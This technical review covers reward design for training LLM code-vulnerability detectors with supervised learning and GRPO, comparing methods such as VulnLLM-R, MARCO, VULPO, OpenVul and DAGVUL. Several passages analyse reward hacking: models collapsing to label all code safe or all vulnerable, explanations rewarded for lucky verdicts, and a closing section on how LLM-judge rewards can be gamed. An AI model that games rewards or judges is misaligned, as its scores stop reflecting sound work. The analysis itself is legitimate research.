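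Weyssow and colleagues found that MSIVD, an older detector, can invent details. Given a Java function that let attackers choose file paths, it described a null pointer dereference in keepalived, an unrelated program. Two security experts preferred R2Vul's explanations to those of MSIVD and an untrained model for more than 90 of 100 functions. The comparison didn't include the supervised version of R2Vul, so it doesn't show whether ORPO improved the explanations.

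ReVD also relies on rationalisation. In *Boosting Vulnerability Detection of LLMs via Curriculum Preference Optimization*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model the CVE record and patch and had it explain what was wrong with the old code and, separately, why the new code was safe. This produced 28,000 examples. The supervised stage trains the student model on the old code, the new code and the difference between them, weighted equally.

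A preference stage follows and runs for several rounds. Each round tests the student on different types of vulnerability and selects more examples of the types it handles badly. If the student is 80% accurate on one type and 30% accurate on another, the chance of selection is 20% for an example of the first type and 70% for an example of the second. The choice of examples therefore adapts to the student, but the teacher still writes the answers.

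The paper's abstract reports accuracy improvements of 12.24% to 22.77%, while its introduction reports 9.08% over earlier methods on PrimeVul and SVEN. *VulInstruct* (2025) also describes ReVD as the best fine-tuned detector on PrimeVul, so the 4.6% from Li and colleagues' reproduction may not be a reliable measure of the original model.

*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) used rejection sampling to train a student model with 7 billion parameters. Two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each analysed every sample eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest analysis with the correct final answer. When every attempt at a sample failed, they added general advice about the type of vulnerability to the prompt and tried again. For file path flaws, for example, the advice was to check whether the program converts a path to its standard form before using it. They wrote 73 pieces of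 advice, which yielded about 30% more training data, and then removed the advice from the student's prompts.

This is a compromise between the two ways of producing examples, because the teacher gets help but isn't told the answer. However, the filter checks the verdict and the CWE category, so an analysis with the wrong root cause can still pass. Finally, the student learned from shortened versions of the analyses, which made it faster and more accurate.

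VulnLLM-R had higher F1 scores than OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both of its teacher models in Python, C/C++ and Java, although it wasn't trained on Java. Nie and colleagues also built an agent that let the model look up functions in a repository. The agent found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five widely used projects. These discoveries are stronger evidence of practical value than a benchmark score, though they don't show how many flaws the agent missed.

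Nie and colleagues also tried GRPO after supervised training, using the samples that both teachers had failed on and a reward based on the verdict and CWE category. The model got worse and labeled vulnerable code as safe much more often. They suspect reward hacking. Training only on very hard samples may have contributed, because most groups of rollouts would have had no fully correct answer to reinforce.

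VulnLLM-R and VULPO-4B also used different safe examples. For VulnLLM-R, Nie and colleagues found that using only patched functions encouraged shortcuts, so they added ordinary functions. VULPO removed ordinary functions because they might contain unrecorded flaws. Neither team tested the other's choice in its own training run, so it is unclear which works better.

### Limits of the VULPO and OpenVul results

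Li and colleagues trained only one base model, Qwen3-4B, and used only C and C++ code. A larger model might gain less because it has already learned more, or gain more because it produces useful rollouts more often. The results also may not carry over to Python and Java, where different flaws are common.

Qwen3-4B may have seen some of the test vulnerabilities before its security training. To check whether this explains the results, the researchers collected vulnerabilities patched after every tested model's training data ended. VULPO-4B still beat DeepSeek-R1 and was competitive with DeepSeek-V3.1, which is reassuring evidence against memorisation. But the test has only 31 patch pairs, too few to rank models with similar scores, because solving one more pair changes P-Pass@8 by over three points.

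Performance also varies by type of flaw. VULPO-4B did better than the other models on use after free, double free and race conditions, where the outcome depends on the order of events. Every model did badly on improper access control. These flaws often consist of a missing permission check, and a model can't recognise one without information about who is supposed to have access. DREA had the same weakness, even though it could search the whole repository.

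Even VULPO-4B gets more than three-quarters of answer pairs wrong. Given code with a known vulnerability, it misses that vulnerability 72% of the time.

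## What happens when the reward checks only the verdict?

The simplest reward for a vulnerability detector compares its verdict with the dataset's label, which requires no judge model or CVE record. But small models trained this way have sometimes learned to give the same verdict for everything, or have become worse at identifying real flaws.

### MARCO's reward

In *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three general-purpose models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters and two Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Li and colleagues call the method MARCO. The training data contained equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions from DiverseVul, with no context from outside each function. The model wrote 12 answers per function. Each answer had to summarise the code, check it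 for vulnerabilities, state whether it was secure and then give a verdict.

A program scored the answers with simple rules:

| What the program checks | Points |
|---|---|
| The answer has the required sections and steps | 4 or 0 |
| The length of the analysis | About 5 at 2,000 tokens, fewer for shorter ones |
| The last step adds something to the verdict instead of repeating it | +1 or −2 |
| The last step is similar enough in meaning to the verdict | If not, the whole answer earns 0 |
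| The verdict matches the label | 4 or 0 |

Only the last row depends on whether the function is vulnerable. An answer that calls `make_buffer` vulnerable because of an overflow that doesn't exist can score as high as one that identifies the missing NULL check.

A reward that simply averaged the verdict score with the combined score for everything else failed. Qwen and the larger Llama model learned the required format but labeled every function in the DiverseVul test set vulnerable, so they were right half the time.

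Simoni and colleagues then changed the weights during training. Their program rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 within each group of 12 answers. The verdict counts for 10% of the total at first, and for 70% to 80% once the model follows the format reliably. The paper describes this shift as gradual, but under its formula the share jumps from 10% to just over 70% when the average format score passes 3 out of 4.

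The verdict score can separate answers only when their verdicts differ. If all 12 answers give the same verdict, any differences in reward come from format, length and wording, and the rescaling stretches even small differences to the full range.

The next table compares the resulting models with supervised versions. The models were trained only on DiverseVul. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the vulnerable and safe classes, so a model that always answers "vulnerable" on balanced data scores only 0.33.

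| Model | Training | DiverseVul | CleanVul | BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | Supervised | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | GRPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama, 3B | Supervised | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Llama, 3B | GRPO | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama, 8B | Supervised | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama, 8B | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

GRPO did better in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. Most of the gain came from recognising safe code. On DiverseVul, for example, the supervised Qwen model recognised 7% of the safe functions, and the GRPO-trained one recognised 61%.

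The supervised models were weak baselines, however, because they learned to output a verdict with no analysis. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of reinforcement learning with the effect of written reasoning. The researchers also chose checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from near the reward's peak to avoid collapsed ones, so the changing weights may have delayed the collapse instead of preventing it.

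Simoni and colleagues also checked whether the explanations had improved, by measuring how similar they were to MITRE's description of the recorded CWE category. For out-of-bounds writes, Qwen's average similarity rose from 41 to 48, where 100 is the closest match. This is weak evidence of better analysis, because an explanation that attributes an out-of-bounds write to the wrong line could score just as well.

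### Verdict and category rewards on Qwen3-4B

Li and colleagues tested simple rewards more directly in *From SFT to RL*. They trained the supervised version of Qwen3-4B further with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. One reward gave +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Another gave +1 for the right CWE category, or a direct parent or child of it, and −1 otherwise.

Both rewards made the model worse. With the verdict reward, it scored lower than the supervised model it had started from. With the category reward, its score fell sharply and it called nearly all code safe. Rewarding the correct root cause improved the same starting model, so GRPO itself was not the problem.

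*VULPO* reports the same two failures, but it adds little independent confirmation because it comes from the same group and uses the same base model and nearly the same data. Nie and colleagues' work on VulnLLM-R provides more independent evidence. Their GRPO run rewarded the verdict and the CWE category, and their model also drifted towards calling vulnerable code safe. Training only on samples that both teacher models had failed on may have contributed to this drift.

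By default, Li and colleagues judged these models on whether they identified the root cause. A model trained with the verdict reward may therefore have scored lower because its explanations got worse, even as its verdicts matched the labels more often.

The original MARCO method has no supervised stage. If the reproduction also had none, its low P-Pass@1 of 11.5% is still a gain from GRPO over the untrained model's 7.5%. MARCO would then be weaker than supervised training on good analyses, but not harmful.

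### Lucky guesses

A reward that checks only the verdict can make a model worse because it reinforces wrong explanations when the verdict is right. Suppose eight rollouts analyse `make_buffer`, a function in which outsiders control a length field. One finds the missing NULL check, two report a buffer overflow that doesn't exist, and five call the function safe. The table shows their advantages under standard GRPO.

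| Rollouts | Verdict reward | Root-cause reward |
|---|---|---|
| One finds the missing check | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Two invent an overflow | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| Five call the code safe | −0.77 | −0.38 |

The verdict reward reinforces each of the two invented overflows as strongly as the one correct analysis. The root-cause reward makes the invented overflows less likely.

For a small model, this imbalance can be large. When the untrained Qwen3-4B correctly called code vulnerable, it gave the right root cause only about 11% of the time, so a verdict reward would have reinforced about eight wrong explanations for every right one. Supervised training improves this ratio but doesn't eliminate the problem.

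The root-cause reward fixes this only for vulnerable code. On patched code, the judge in *From SFT to RL* accepts any analysis that finds no vulnerabilities, so a model that overlooks the repair, such as a new NULL check, and calls the function safe still earns the full reward.

### Why calling everything safe can pay

The collapse under the category reward has a different cause. The model has to name the right type of flaw to earn the reward on vulnerable code, but it only has to say "safe" to earn it on patched code.

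A simple calculation shows when this makes it profitable to stop looking for flaws. Suppose the training data consist of patch pairs and the rewards are +1 and −1. The model is right on a share q of the vulnerable samples and raises false alarms on a share f of the patched ones. Its average rewards are:

Vulnerable code: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Patched code: (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

All code: (2q − 1 + 1 − 2f) / 2 = q − f

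A model that always says "safe" earns −1 on every vulnerable sample and +1 on every patched one, for an average of 0. Looking for flaws therefore earns a higher average reward only if q is greater than f. If the model names the right flaw in 15% of vulnerable samples (q = 0.15) and raises false alarms on 25% of patched ones (f = 0.25), it averages 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, which is less than it would earn by calling everything safe.

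One remedy is to multiply the rewards and penalties on vulnerable samples by a weight, w. The averages become:

Looking for flaws: [w(2q − 1) + (1 − 2f)] / 2

Always saying "safe": (1 − w) / 2

The difference between the two average rewards is wq − f, so looking for flaws scores higher than always saying "safe" only if wq is greater than f. With w = 2, the model in the example averages −0.45 when it looks for flaws and −0.50 when it always says "safe", so looking now scores higher by 0.05. The two strategies score the same when w is 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67.

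The same calculation helps explain why MARCO's first reward could lead to the opposite collapse. If only the verdict matters, always answering "vulnerable" also averages 0, because q and f are both 1. The reward then favors neither fixed answer for a model that can't tell the two classes apart. Under a category reward, "vulnerable" alone gets nothing on the vulnerable half of the data, while "safe" still gets the full reward on the patched half.

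Always answering "vulnerable" and always answering "safe" earn the same reward, so something else must determine which one the model settles on. The model's starting tendency alone doesn't explain it. When asked to reason, the untrained Qwen 2.5 leaned towards "safe", detecting only 19% of DiverseVul's vulnerable functions and recognising 75% of the safe ones, yet training pushed it to call everything vulnerable. Simoni and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of the task, which doesn't explain why the model settled on "vulnerable" rather than "safe".

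Training settings can also affect the balance. MARCO's training objective includes a small penalty, separate from the reward, for drifting from the starting model. When the researchers increased this penalty a hundredfold, the model correctly cleared more safe code but missed more vulnerabilities.

The values of q and f above are illustrative. Under the root-cause standard, the supervised Qwen3-4B found the recorded flaw in 17.3% of vulnerable samples and reported it in 5.4% of patched ones. Looking for flaws would therefore raise the average reward even without a weight, which fits with the success of the root-cause reward. But the samples differ widely, and GRPO calculates advantages separately for each one.

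### Samples that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts miss the flaw in a vulnerable sample, each earns −1. The mean reward is also −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the sample. A weight of 2 doesn't help, because each reward and the mean become −2 and the advantages are still zero.

The patched half of the same pair may still produce an update. If six rollouts call it safe and two raise a false alarm, each "safe" answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each false alarm has −1.73. The pair therefore trains the model only to report fewer flaws. Across many hard pairs, such updates can push a model towards answering "safe", even if looking for flaws is worthwhile on average because the model occasionally finds easier ones.

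Once the collapse is complete, training can't easily reverse it. If every rollout ends with the verdict "safe", all eight rollouts for each vulnerable sample get a reward of −1, and all eight for each patched sample get +1. All the advantages are then zero, so the rewards no longer change the model. The same happens if every verdict is "vulnerable".

When the advantage is zero, GRPO neither rewards nor discourages any behaviour, so the model receives no correction and can recover only if some rollouts happen to differ. Simoni and colleagues say that GRPO rewards trivial behaviour in this state, which is not strictly accurate.

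### VULPO's two weights

Li and colleagues use two weights in *VULPO* to counter the drift towards "safe". The label weight, like w in the example above, is greater than 1 for vulnerable samples, so it increases both the reward for finding the recorded flaw and the penalty for missing it. The sample weight is larger for harder samples, where fewer of the eight rollouts are right.

Under standard GRPO, applying either weight to the rewards would leave the advantages unchanged, because all the rollouts for a sample share the same weights. Multiplying every reward in a group by w also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by w, so it cancels:

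(w × r_i − w × mean) / (w × standard deviation) = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

VULPO therefore leaves out the division by the standard deviation and applies the weights to the advantages:

A_i = label weight × sample weight × (r_i − mean)

Without the division, multiplying the rewards by the weights before subtracting the mean would give the same result. The weights only need to be applied where no later step removes them.

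Li and colleagues also argue that dividing by the standard deviation favours easy samples over hard ones, but this is only partly right. Standard GRPO gives a correct rollout a much larger advantage when it is the only correct one in eight than when seven are correct. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how models exploit LLM judges, likewise concludes that this kind of normalisation makes each reward worth more on hard prompts. On easy samples, the division instead enlarges the penalty for a rare mistake.

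An earlier version of *VULPO* gives three values for the sample weight: 3 when no rollout is right, 1 when half are right and 0 when all are. The curve 3(1 − c)^1.585, where c is the share of right rollouts, passes through all three points. The table below uses this curve, rewards of +1 and −1, and a label weight of 1.

| Right rollouts out of eight | Sample weight | Standard GRPO: right / wrong | With the sample weight: right / wrong |
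|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 2.43 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +4.25 / −0.61 |
| 2 | 1.90 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +2.85 / −0.95 |
| 4 | 1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.11 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.03 / −0.19 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

VULPO's sample weighting gives a rare success on a hard sample much more influence than a rare mistake on an easy one, while standard GRPO counts the two equally. The largest weight has no effect, because it applies to groups in which every rollout is wrong and every advantage is already zero. VULPO therefore can't learn from a flaw that no rollout finds.

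The sample weight also reduces the penalty for some false alarms. If seven rollouts correctly clear a patched function and one reports the repaired flaw, the weight shrinks that report's advantage from −2.65 to −0.19. This may have contributed to the rise in VULPO-4B's false alarms during reinforcement learning, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the false-alarm rate also nearly doubled for OpenVul, which used standard GRPO.

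### How much the weights helped

Li and colleagues trained the model with each weight alone, with both, and with neither. All four versions kept VULPO's more detailed reward, which also scores location and explanation.

| Weights used | P-Pass@1 | P-Pass@8 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.91% | 44.87% | 36.67% |
| Sample weight only | 20.13% | 46.19% | 37.33% |
| Label weight only | 20.58% | 47.21% | 38.52% |
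| Both | 22.60% | 53.91% | 40.09% |

Using both weights raised P-Pass@1 by 2.69 points and P-Pass@8 by about nine. One weight alone raised P-Pass@1 by 0.22 points, and the other by 0.67. The combined gain in P-Pass@1 is three times the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that each weight makes the other more useful. But the table has one score for each setting, and 0.22 points is only about 17 of 7,880 answer pairs, so the small differences could be due to chance.

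The version with neither weight scored five points higher than the supervised model instead of collapsing, so the detailed reward must already have prevented most of the damage seen with simpler rewards. OpenVul also used neither weight and scored 21.1%, higher than the versions of VULPO with only one weight. Its reward differed somewhat from VULPO's, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the design of the reward matters at least as much as the weights.

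The label weight also has to be the right size. When it was too small, the model had a low P-Pass@8, which Li and colleagues interpret as too much caution about reporting flaws. Increasing the weight improved both P-Pass scores up to a point, but raising it further lowered performance. They suspect that a very large weight makes the model favour a few patterns that earn high rewards on vulnerable code.

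The earlier calculation also shows how a large weight could do harm in another way. The model in that example names the right flaw in 15% of vulnerable samples (q = 0.15) and raises false alarms on 25% of patched ones (f = 0.25). A less careful model names the right flaw in 25% of vulnerable samples but raises false alarms on 60% of patched ones. The table gives wq − f, how much more each model would earn than one that always says "safe".

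| Weight on vulnerable samples | More careful model | Less careful model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| 5 | +0.50 | +0.65 |

With a weight of 2, only the more careful model gets a higher reward than a model that labels all code "safe". With a weight above 3.5, the less careful model gets the highest reward, even though it raises false alarms on more than half of the patched code.

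## How are location and explanation built into the reward?

A reward of +1 for the right root cause and −1 for anything else gives a precise account of a flaw the same score as a vague one that barely satisfies the judge. VULPO and OpenVul therefore score the verdict, the location and the explanation separately. DAGVUL, a method from Lu and colleagues, has the model write its analysis as a set of linked steps and checks whether every step leads to a conclusion.

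### VULPO's reward

VULPO's judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gives each rollout three scores. The verdict score is +1 or −1, and the location and explanation scores are each 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is:

Right verdict: R = 0.4 × verdict + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × explanation

Wrong verdict: R = −0.4

Location and explanation count only if the verdict is correct, a rule called a gate. The answer must give its reasoning first and then the final answer, and it loses another 0.2 if it ignores this format. Rewards therefore range from −0.6 to 1 before VULPO applies its weights for vulnerable and difficult samples.

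The judge compares each answer with a checklist based on the CVE description, the commit message and the patch:

| Score | Vulnerable code | Patched code |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | +1 if the answer names the recorded type of flaw, whatever else it reports | +1 if the answer calls the code safe or reports only other flaws |
| Location | 1 for quoting the flawed code, 0.5 for naming the right variable or quoting far too much | 1 for quoting the check that the patch added, 0.5 for a near miss |
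| Explanation | 1 for the root cause and its consequence, 0.5 for the general problem without the details | 1 for why the new code prevents the flaw, 0.5 for a vague statement that the code is safe |

For a vulnerable function, a verdict is correct here only if it also identifies the right type of vulnerability. The recorded type for `make_buffer` is a null pointer dereference, so calling the function vulnerable because of a nonexistent overflow counts as a wrong verdict. The judge compares types by meaning, so the answer doesn't need the same CWE number as the record.

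### Four answers to one patch pair

The next table shows the scores for four invented answers about `make_buffer`. Two are about the vulnerable version and two are about the patched version, which adds a NULL check before the call to `memset`.

| Version | Answer | Verdict | Location | Explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Reports a null pointer dereference, quotes the call to `memset` and explains that it crashes when `malloc` returns NULL | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
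| Vulnerable | Reports a null pointer dereference, but blames callers for not checking the returned pointer and quotes no code | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Patched | Calls the code safe and quotes the new line, but says only that the function handles errors | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Patched | Reports that `memset` can still write through NULL | −1 | not counted | not counted | −0.4 |

The answer that blames the callers would get −1 under a root-cause reward, but it gets +0.4 under the detailed reward because it names the right type of flaw. The detailed reward therefore penalizes a wrong explanation less on vulnerable code.

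On patched code, a model that overlooks the new line and simply calls the function safe no longer earns the maximum reward. It earns 0.4, or 0.6 if the judge gives half marks for a vague statement that the code is safe.

This difference also makes looking for flaws more worthwhile. A complete answer on vulnerable code earns 1.4 points more than a miss, while a bare "safe" on patched code earns only 0.8 points more than a false alarm. This is like weighting vulnerable samples 1.75 times (1.4/0.8) as heavily as patched ones. If the judge gives bare "safe" answers half marks for explanation, the gap on patched code grows to 1.0 and the weight falls to 1.4.

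In the earlier example, the weight on vulnerable samples had to be about 1.67 before looking for flaws earned more reward than always answering "safe". A built-in weight of 1.75 would be just enough, but 1.4 would not, so how the judge treats vague answers could change which strategy earns more. The calculation also assumes full marks for every flaw the model finds, and lower marks would reduce the built-in weight.

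### What the gate prevents and what it costs

Suppose a rollout quotes the call to `memset`, explains that `buf` may be NULL, and concludes that `make_buffer` is safe because allocations rarely fail. Without the gate, it would earn −0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. Any correctly formatted answer with the right verdict would still earn more, at least 0.4.

However, GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same sample. Without the gate, if all eight rollouts called the function safe, this rollout would have the highest reward, and training would make its whole text more likely, including the wrong conclusion. With the gate, all eight get −0.4 and the sample has no effect. The gate also gives no credit to an answer that quotes the new check in patched code but still reports the flaw.

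An earlier version of VULPO's reward used a different rule for a related problem. Some models concluded in their reasoning that the code was safe but then called it vulnerable in the final answer. That version gave any such answer the lowest score on everything.

The gate also discards useful information. The rollout that noted `buf` could be NULL came much closer to the flaw than one that found nothing suspicious, yet both earn −0.4. An answer that explains the missing check well but calls it a buffer overflow also earns −0.4.

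This loss matters most on hard samples. Even after supervised training, Qwen3-4B missed the recorded flaw in about 83% of its answers on vulnerable code, so many groups of rollouts probably contain only misses. Partial credit could give the model something to learn from in those groups, but it could also train it to quote suspicious lines without determining whether they are dangerous.

### Which answers the reward reinforces

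The table below shows the advantages for eight rollouts on the vulnerable version of `make_buffer` under standard GRPO, which OpenVul uses. One rollout fully explains the missing check, two identify the right type of flaw but attribute it to the callers and quote no code, and five classify the function as safe.

| Rollouts | Plain verdict reward | Root-cause reward | Detailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
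| One explains the missing check | +1.29 | +2.65 | +1.99 |
| Two blame the callers | +1.29 | −0.38 | +0.83 |
| Five call the code safe | −0.77 | −0.38 | −0.73 |

The detailed reward reinforces the correct explanation most, but it also reinforces the two wrong ones, which the root-cause reward discourages. Small models such as the untrained Qwen3-4B commonly make this kind of error. Qwen3-4B often named the right category but explained an unrelated flaw.

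Now suppose that no rollout explains the flaw correctly. Three blame the callers and five call the code safe. The root-cause reward gives all eight −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The detailed reward gives the three an advantage of +1.29 and the five −0.77, the same as if the three explanations had been perfect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between earning 0.4 and earning 1.

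VULPO leaves out that division. Before it applies its other weights, the three wrong explanations would each have an advantage of +0.50, compared with about +0.88 if they had been fully right.

Reinforcing a half-right answer isn't necessarily harmful. A model that has learned to flag a possible null pointer dereference may later produce a rollout that explains it correctly, and that rollout will earn a higher reward. The risk is that the model learns to name likely types of flaw and makes no further progress.

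### A complete answer on a real flaw

CVE-2023-1079 is a use-after-free in a Linux driver for ASUS keyboards. When the backlight brightness changes, the driver calls `schedule_work()` to update the hardware a little later. If someone unplugs the keyboard in the meantime, the kernel can free memory before the delayed update uses it. The fix checks a flag, `removed`, and schedules the update only if the device is still connected.

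VULPO-4B's analysis covers everything the reward requires. It names the type of flaw, points to the call to `schedule_work()` and describes the dangerous order of events. For the patched version, it explains how the new flag prevents the problem. Some much larger models called the vulnerable version safe because a lock protects the brightness value, although the driver releases that lock before the delayed update runs.

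But VULPO-4B also assumed that the code that runs when the keyboard is removed doesn't cancel pending updates. The prompt doesn't include that code. The model noted that the function itself cancels nothing and concluded that the driver was vulnerable. The explanation score measures agreement with the CVE record, so a model can earn full marks for a conclusion that fits the record, even if it relies on an assumption about code missing from the prompt.

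### OpenVul's root-cause reward and specifications

In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues compared a root-cause reward with one almost identical to VULPO's. The root-cause reward is +1 for an answer that meets the root-cause standard and −1 for any other. On vulnerable code, an answer with the wrong root cause earns −1, the same as one that finds nothing. On patched code, an answer that reports other flaws earns +1, the same as a plain "safe". The judge labels all four kinds of answer separately, but the reward doesn't use these finer distinctions.

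The more detailed reward uses a specification for each sample, a short checklist of what a good answer must contain. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B writes this specification from the code, its context, the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. For the vulnerable version of `make_buffer`, it might require the answer to identify a null pointer dereference, point to the call to `memset`, and explain that `malloc` can return NULL. The judge then scores each rollout against this checklist, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and the same gate.

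Li and colleagues gave the type of flaw a weight of 0.4, its location 0.2 and the explanation 0.4. They chose these values after seeing that many answers named the right type of flaw but not the right code, and that some found the right code but explained the flaw incorrectly. These common problems are a reason to score all three, but they don't establish that these are the best weights.

Specifications also change what counts as a mistake on patched code. Suppose developers fix an out-of-bounds access and the model reports another one elsewhere in the same function. The root-cause reward accepts this report because its cause is different. With a specification, the judge checks whether the model reported the old type of flaw, so the same report could earn −0.4. The second flaw may be real, so the specification could penalize a correct finding.

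The location item is also harder to write for some patches. GPT-OSS-120B's instructions are to take the flawed code from the lines that the patch removed, but a patch that only adds a check, such as the one for `make_buffer` or for CVE-2025-21982, removes no lines. The model then has to choose which existing line to list in the specification, and a poor choice would affect the score of every rollout on that sample.

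Li and colleagues caution that specifications take extra design work and computing time. Their training set needs 15,594 specifications, one for each sample. One pass through the data with eight rollouts per sample requires 124,752 judgements, so the specifications add about one call for every eight judgements. Later passes add no more calls because the program can reuse the specifications. The design work may be the larger burden, particularly for someone adapting the method to another language or another kind of flaw.

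### Which reward produced OpenVul's best result?

Li and colleagues describe the root-cause reward as their default because it is simpler, but they report that OpenVul's main result, a P-Pass@1 of 21.1%, came from training with specifications. A reader could easily mistakenly attribute that score to the default method.

The best guide to the default is the experiment on ordering training samples. With all the training data, the three orderings gave these ranges:

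| Measure | Root-cause reward, three orderings | OpenVul, with specifications |
|---|---|---|
| P-Pass@1 | 18.8% to 18.9% | 21.1% |
| P-Pass@8 | 41.3% to 42.4% | 47.0% |
| F1 | 34.4% to 35.0% | 38.3% |

The detailed reward may not account for the whole gap. VULPO without its difficulty weights used nearly the same reward as OpenVul and scored 19.9%, only one point above the root-cause runs. OpenVul could have scored higher because of chance or differences in setup. The two results suggest that adding location and explanation improves P-Pass@1 by roughly one to two points.

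### Removing VULPO's location and explanation scores

An earlier version of VULPO tested what the location and explanation scores contribute by removing both together while keeping the difficulty weights. Its full reward gave +0.6 or −0.6 depending on whether the model identified the flaw, and up to 0.2 each for location and explanation.

| Reward | Single answers right | Samples right at least once in eight attempts | F1 |
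|---|---|---|---|
| Without location and explanation | 67.9% | 96.5% | 68.5% |
| With location and explanation | 68.3% | 97.9% | 70.5% |

These percentages are much higher than the P-Pass scores because they count each answer separately instead of requiring both halves of a patch pair to be right. The extra scores improved every measure, but the gain for single answers was only 0.34 points, which could be due to chance because there is only one result for each setting.

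A small gain is unsurprising because identifying the flaw already dominated the reward, and location and explanation mainly separated better correct answers from worse ones. The measures in the table don't capture improvements among answers that were already correct. For example, if training taught the model to quote the exact line instead of a whole block, its score in the table wouldn't change.

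This version's judge, GPT-4.1 mini, may also have hidden some of the effect, because it sometimes accepts a wrong explanation when the type of flaw is right. The current reward gives explanation twice as much weight and uses a stronger judge, so its effect could be larger.

VULPO's ablation removed location and explanation together, so it can't show which was responsible for the gain. It also didn't test other weights or remove the gate. Someone designing a similar reward would therefore have to test, for instance, whether location should get more than 0.2, or whether a near miss should score higher than an answer that finds nothing.

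### Rewarding an analysis written as a graph

VULPO gives the whole explanation a single score. Lu and colleagues found that errors in an explanation often build on one another, so they designed DAGVUL to make the connections between steps explicit.

The name refers to a directed acyclic graph, a set of linked points in which no path returns to where it started. Here the points are steps in an analysis, and a step can rely only on earlier ones. An analysis of `make_buffer` could look like this:

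1. Fact: `buf` holds the result of `malloc(len)`.
2. Fact: `malloc` returns NULL if it can't find enough memory.
3. Fact: `memset` writes to the address in `buf`.
4. Inference from steps 1 and 2: `buf` can be NULL.
5. Conclusion from steps 3 and 4: `memset` can write through NULL, so the code is vulnerable.

Facts must come directly from the code or from the definitions of the functions it uses. Each inference must cite the steps it relies on and name the kind of analysis used, such as following data through the program. A conclusion is either a confirmed flaw or an argument that an existing safeguard makes the code safe. If any conclusion confirms a flaw, the verdict is "vulnerable".

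DAGVUL's reward is a weighted sum of two parts. For the first, ordinary code checks whether every path that starts from a fact reaches a conclusion. If the model left out step 4 and based its conclusion only on step 3, steps 1 and 2 would not connect to the conclusion and the analysis would fail the check. For the second, DeepSeek-R1 judges whether the conclusion agrees with the reference explanation.

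The structural check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't test whether the steps are true. An analysis could pass with the false conclusion that `memset` writes past the end of the block, as long as its steps connect. The judge should reject that conclusion, but it might miss a false intermediate step in an analysis that reaches the right one.

### How DAGVUL was trained

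DeepSeek-R1 had the reference explanations when it wrote the example analyses. This method, called rationalisation, worked badly for Li and colleagues because the student model learned to invent details. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent the same problem by rejecting any analysis that used telltale terms from the reference or resembled its wording too closely. They allowed three more attempts before discarding a sample.

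DeepSeek-R1 then turned the remaining analyses into graphs, and a program removed steps that did not lead to a conclusion. It also discarded samples in which an inference supporting a flaw was not based on any earlier step. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 graphs and found none invalid. The final set has 4,041 vulnerable and 4,116 patched samples.

The student model imitated these graphs for three epochs. It then practised with GRPO on 2,178 samples, writing 16 rollouts for each.

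An earlier version of the paper gives results for two 8-billion-parameter models before and after the GRPO stage. The test set has 57 patch pairs, and an answer on vulnerable code is marked correct only if its explanation is right. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model and prompt | Flaws found, SFT | Flaws found, GRPO | False alarms, SFT | False alarms, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
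| Qwen3, basic prompt | 32 | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Qwen3, CWE category given | 35 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron, basic prompt | 29 | 29 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron, CWE category given | 38 | 39 | 16 | 11 |

GRPO improved the reasoning F1 score in all four rows, by 4 to 8 points. In three of them, nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. By contrast, VULPO-4B found more flaws during reinforcement learning but also reported more that had already been repaired. The difference may arise because DAGVUL requires an argument for why code is safe, but the two projects also used different data and judges.

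The graph format didn't help Qwen3 by itself. With the basic prompt and no security training, the model's reasoning F1 was 60.4% when it wrote graphs and 65.7% when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Supervised training on the ordinary analyses didn't help either, leaving the score at 64.5%. The same kind of training raised the Llama model's score from 39.6% to 52.7% with ordinary reasoning.

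Training taught both models to connect their steps. The share of analyses that passed the structural check rose from 32.9% to 73.3% for Qwen3 and from 44.7% to 68.0% for the Llama model. GRPO training added the structural check and the judge's score at the same time, so comparing it with SFT doesn't show how much each contributed to the better explanations.

The current version of the paper reports a reasoning F1 of 78.9% for DAGVUL's 8-billion-parameter model when the prompt names the CWE category, and 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is so small that four fewer false alarms would produce that difference.

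## How can a reward for location and explanation be gamed?

VULPO and OpenVul reward an answer when an LLM judge decides that it names the right flaw, quotes the right code and gives the right reason. A bad answer can earn this reward if the judge makes a mistake, or if the marking rules give credit for something other than a sound analysis. Li and colleagues measured the judges' mistakes. The weaknesses in the rules can be inferred from the judges' instructions, but nobody has reported a trained detector exploiting them.

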